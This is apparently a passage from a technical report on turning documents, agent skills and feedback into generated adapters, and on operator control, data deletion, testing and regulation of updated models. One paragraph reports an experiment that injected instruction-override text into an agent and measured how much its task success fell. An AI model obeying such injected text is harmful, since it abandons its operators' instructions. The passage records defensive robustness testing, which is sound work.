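Training adjusts only the small network, to make the model's answers with the merged adapter match those it gives with each document's own adapter. The table gives F1 scores on SQuAD for two and ten documents.

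| Method | Doc-to-LoRA, 2 | Doc-to-LoRA, 10 | SHINE, 2 | SHINE, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each document's own adapter | 66.8 | 66.8 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| Adapters added | 30.9 | 0.6 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| Adapters added, then scaled to normal size | 26.6 | 20.0 | 44.9 | 21.7 |
| Adapters averaged, then compressed | 48.5 | 15.5 | 44.6 | 23.6 |
| Latents averaged | 47.6 | 18.6 | 45.4 | 23.5 |
| Latent Merger | 50.7 | 21.0 | 50.2 | 30.2 |

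Scaling the sum back to normal size improves SHINE's scores a great deal, which suggests that the oversized part the adapters share causes much of the drop in performance. It can't be the only cause, since the scaled sums still score far below the separate adapters. Yang and colleagues did not directly test whether similarity between adapters causes the drop.

Merging the latents before decoding them into adapters gives the best scores, but the timing of the merge may not be the main reason. Averaging the latents works about as well as averaging the finished adapters. Most of the gain for SHINE comes from the trained correction, and all the rival methods were untrained. A correction trained on the finished adapter weights might have helped too.

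Ten documents are still too many for one small adapter. With its adapters merged, Doc-to-LoRA scored 21.0, close to the 18.5 that the same model reached on SQuAD with no passage, although that earlier evaluation used a different measure. For now, the practical choice is to keep the adapters separate and load the right one, but this fails when a question depends on several documents.

### Skills stored as adapters

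Agents are language models that act in several steps, and many rely on skills, which are written procedures for a type of task. The agent software normally puts the skill in the prompt at every step. *LatentSkill* (2026) uses a hypernetwork with SHINE's architecture to turn each skill into an adapter for Qwen3-8B. The hypernetwork trained on about 171,000 public skill documents and then on 737 records of OpenAI's o3 model carrying out tasks.

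The next table gives the percentage of household tasks completed in a text-based simulation, the percentage of search questions answered exactly, and a score out of 100 for online shopping. The fine-tuned model trained on the same o3 records as the hypernetwork and still had the skill in its prompt.

| Test | No skill | Skill in the prompt | Skill in the prompt, fine-tuned model | Skill as an adapter |
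|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, familiar settings | 43.6 | 52.9 | 53.6 | 74.3 |
| Household tasks, new settings | 47.0 | 56.0 | 51.5 | 69.4 |
| Search questions | 28.1 | 32.6 | 34.2 | 35.6 |
| Online shopping | 10.3 | 6.7 | not tested | 23.9 |

The adapters also cut the number of prompt tokens by about 64% on the household tasks. Fine-tuning on the o3 records barely helped the prompted model, so the extra training data alone doesn't explain the adapters' lead. The most surprising result is on shopping, where the skill text made the prompted model worse but the adapter helped, even though the hypernetwork had seen no shopping records.

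Part of the lead on household tasks may come from tuning. An operator can multiply an adapter by a strength from 0 (off) to 1 or more. The score of 74.3% matches the best result from nine strengths tried on those same tasks, which came at 0.6. Operators therefore need to test an adapter's strength as much as its content, because at a strength of 1.2, success fell to 22.9% in familiar settings and 8.2% in new ones, far below what the model achieved with no skill.

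Combining skills did not always help. In tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp, the agent solved 21 of 31 cases using the skill for looking at objects. It solved 20 after the researchers added the full adapter for picking up objects, and 25 when they instead split both skills into components and included the shared components only once. This fits the arithmetic above, since adding two full adapters counts the shared part twice, but 31 cases are too few to be conclusive.

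### Corrections turned into weights

*vSFT*, from November 2026, applies the same idea to corrections. After a failed attempt, a supervisor model writes feedback consisting of a diagnosis of the failure and a reusable skill. A hypernetwork based on Doc-to-LoRA then converts the instructions, the examples and the most recent feedback into an adapter, and the agent tries again, up to ten times.

Reflexion, the prompting counterpart of vSFT, puts written feedback into the agent's prompt. With Qwen3-4B as both agent and supervisor, vSFT completed an average of 92.7% of household tasks and Reflexion 78.8%. On online shopping, the success rates were 49.0% for vSFT and 30.8% for Reflexion. Fine-tuning the agent before using Reflexion raised its household average to 83.1%, so some of the difference comes from training on the benchmark. Among tasks that both methods failed on the first attempt, vSFT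 still later completed more.

A larger model can get the same result without a hypernetwork. Qwen3-32B with Reflexion completed 96.0% of the household tasks. vSFT also needs a clear signal of failure and permission to retry. Both are available in a simulated shop but often not when a purchase is real.

vSFT is suitable for long use because each new adapter replaces the previous one, and the hypernetwork generates it from stored text instead of from the old adapter. Errors therefore can't build up in the weights, and an operator can read the feedback behind every change. The text store keeps only a fixed number of recent entries, so old lessons eventually drop out. Merging the adapters from many tasks into one permanent adapter also worked better than a single attempt with ordinary vSFT on tasks from outside the merged set.

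### Reading, undoing, deleting and testing

The form in which a system stores its lessons determines how much control an operator has over them.

| What the operator wants to do | Text in the prompt | Separate adapters | Shared weights with repeated updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read what the system learned | Read the text | Read the source text, if anyone kept it | No direct way |
| Undo a lesson | Remove the text | Unload the adapter | Restore an older version and lose later lessons |
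| Delete one user's data | Delete the text and its cache | Delete the text, the adapter and any merged copies | Retrain without the data |
| Keep users apart | Separate prompts and caches | Separate adapters | Not possible within one set of weights |
| Test before use | Run test cases with the text | Run test cases with each adapter | Run test cases on every new version |

People can read a text and still be unable to tell what effect it will have. The shopping skill lowered the agent's score, which nobody would have guessed from reading it.

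Good records make weight changes easier to reverse. *Macaron-V1* (2026) stores every update as a fixed adapter file, along with the data and test results behind it. Experience from use goes into later updates but never changes the weights automatically. Keeping the source material also helps when the base model changes. *Microfitting* (2026) stores one adapter per document for a frozen model with 284 billion parameters, and describes regenerating them all after an upgrade.

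Deletion is hardest once data has shaped a set of weights, because weights can hold recoverable copies. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, rebuild old training images from a trained classifier. They start with random images xᵢ and adjust them, along with a factor λᵢ for each, to minimise

‖θ − Σ λᵢ∇f(θ; xᵢ)‖²

Here θ is the network's weights and f is its output. The method works because, under certain conditions, training brings the weights close to a weighted sum of the network's gradients on its training examples. Images that satisfy the equation therefore tend to resemble the training images. The theory covers fairly simple networks without parts such as bias terms, so it doesn't show that the method would work on a large language model. A generated adapter is a more obvious risk, since SHINE and *LatentSkill* train their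 hypernetworks to make adapters from which the model can reproduce a text. An operator who has to delete a document should treat any adapter generated from it as another copy.

Moving skills from the prompt into an adapter partly protects them from some attacks. When *LatentSkill* added text meant to override the agent's instructions, success on household tasks fell from 52.9% to 8.6% with the skill in the prompt and from 74.3% to 38.6% with the skill in the adapter.

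Average scores are a poor test of an updated model. *ContinualDrive* (2026) updated driving planners on one group of traffic scenarios and tested them on the others. In its main run with one planner, an update changed the outcome from success to failure or the reverse in 26% to 29% of the other scenarios, while the overall success rate fell by 0.6 to 6 percentage points. Operators therefore need to compare the old and new versions case by case. They also need to test safety behaviour separately, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even on harmless data. AI Engineer's *continual learning* reports this finding from a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2.

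*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) points out that periodic testing assumes the model does not change between tests, but a continually updated model does. *RADE* (2026) recommends keeping new preferences and policies in memory at first and changing weights only for stable patterns, with regression tests around each change. A hypernetwork can generate thousands of adapters a day, too many to test each one fully, so its operator has to test the hypernetwork on a sample of inputs and hope the sample covers what users will send.

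### How regulators treat updates

How European rules apply to a modified model depends mostly on the size of the change. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model generally becomes a provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Its obligations as a provider then cover only the modification.

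None of the three methods comes close to this limit in ordinary use. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, so the limit for that model is a third of that, or about 2.4 × 10²³. Prompting involves no training. Five gradient steps on an adapter for a 10,000-token document take 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, so a company would have to process about 150 million documents to reach the limit. Even meta-training a hypernetwork would use less than a tenth of it, based on the 1.9 × 10²² operations estimated for Doc-to-LoRA. But compute is a weak measure of how much a model has changed, because a small amount of training can change behaviour a great deal, as the drop in old accuracy from 100% to 5.43% showed.

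The US Food and Drug Administration looks at the content of a change instead. Under guidance the agency finalised in December 2024, the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended changes, how they will be made and tested, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each one. The plan must also state whether updates are automatic and whether they apply to all devices or only to some, such as those in one hospital.

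A regular retraining procedure with fixed tests fits this format well. A hypernetwork that writes new weights for every patient fits less easily, because its maker would probably have to show that it is safe across the whole range of patients.

### Scheduled retraining

Most companies whose data keeps changing use the simpler method of retraining the model at intervals and testing it before release. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) found that in almost every scenario, models deteriorated quickly without retraining. A fixed schedule was enough to prevent this if retraining was frequent, for example after every five batches of material.

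A deployed system that retrains its models needs to test each new version before using it, because new versions often fail. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a system that manages more than 200 pairs of models in car factories. It retrains about three times per product each quarter, mostly after changes to equipment or processes, and 22% of the retrained models fail their tests on past data. A conventional controller takes over when no approved model is available.

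Retraining from scratch also requires the old data, which a factory may be unable to keep because of its volume or internal rules. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, tested the reconstruction technique described above as a way around this at the engineering company Bosch. Before each update, the technique rebuilds approximate old examples from the current weights and mixes them with the new data, which gives the benefit of replay without a stored archive. The paper reports large improvements on predictive maintenance, using sensor data from a high-volume precision-machining process, and on public datasets. Because the weights retain enough information to rebuild approximate old examples, deleting data from the model is also difficult.

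Another Bosch production line uses a maintenance chatbot that keeps its knowledge of faults outside the model's weights. *SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes how the chatbot searches a database of past faults and puts the relevant entries in a language model's prompt. Staff can fill gaps by editing the database, without retraining the model. In eight months the chatbot gave 10,664 answers, and maintenance experts confirmed that 400 (3.75%) were wrong. The true error rate may be higher, because the experts checked only the answers that users had flagged. The chatbot explains faults to people, while the predictive model works from streams of sensor readings, so their results can't show which method is better.

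For numerical data, in-context models can sometimes replace scheduled retraining. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) compared two such models with conventional models trained on 2020 data. Retraining the conventional models whenever their data shifted reduced their average error by 4.4% in 2021 and by 18.4% in 2024, as the original training data aged. The two in-context models remained more accurate throughout, with their weights fixed.
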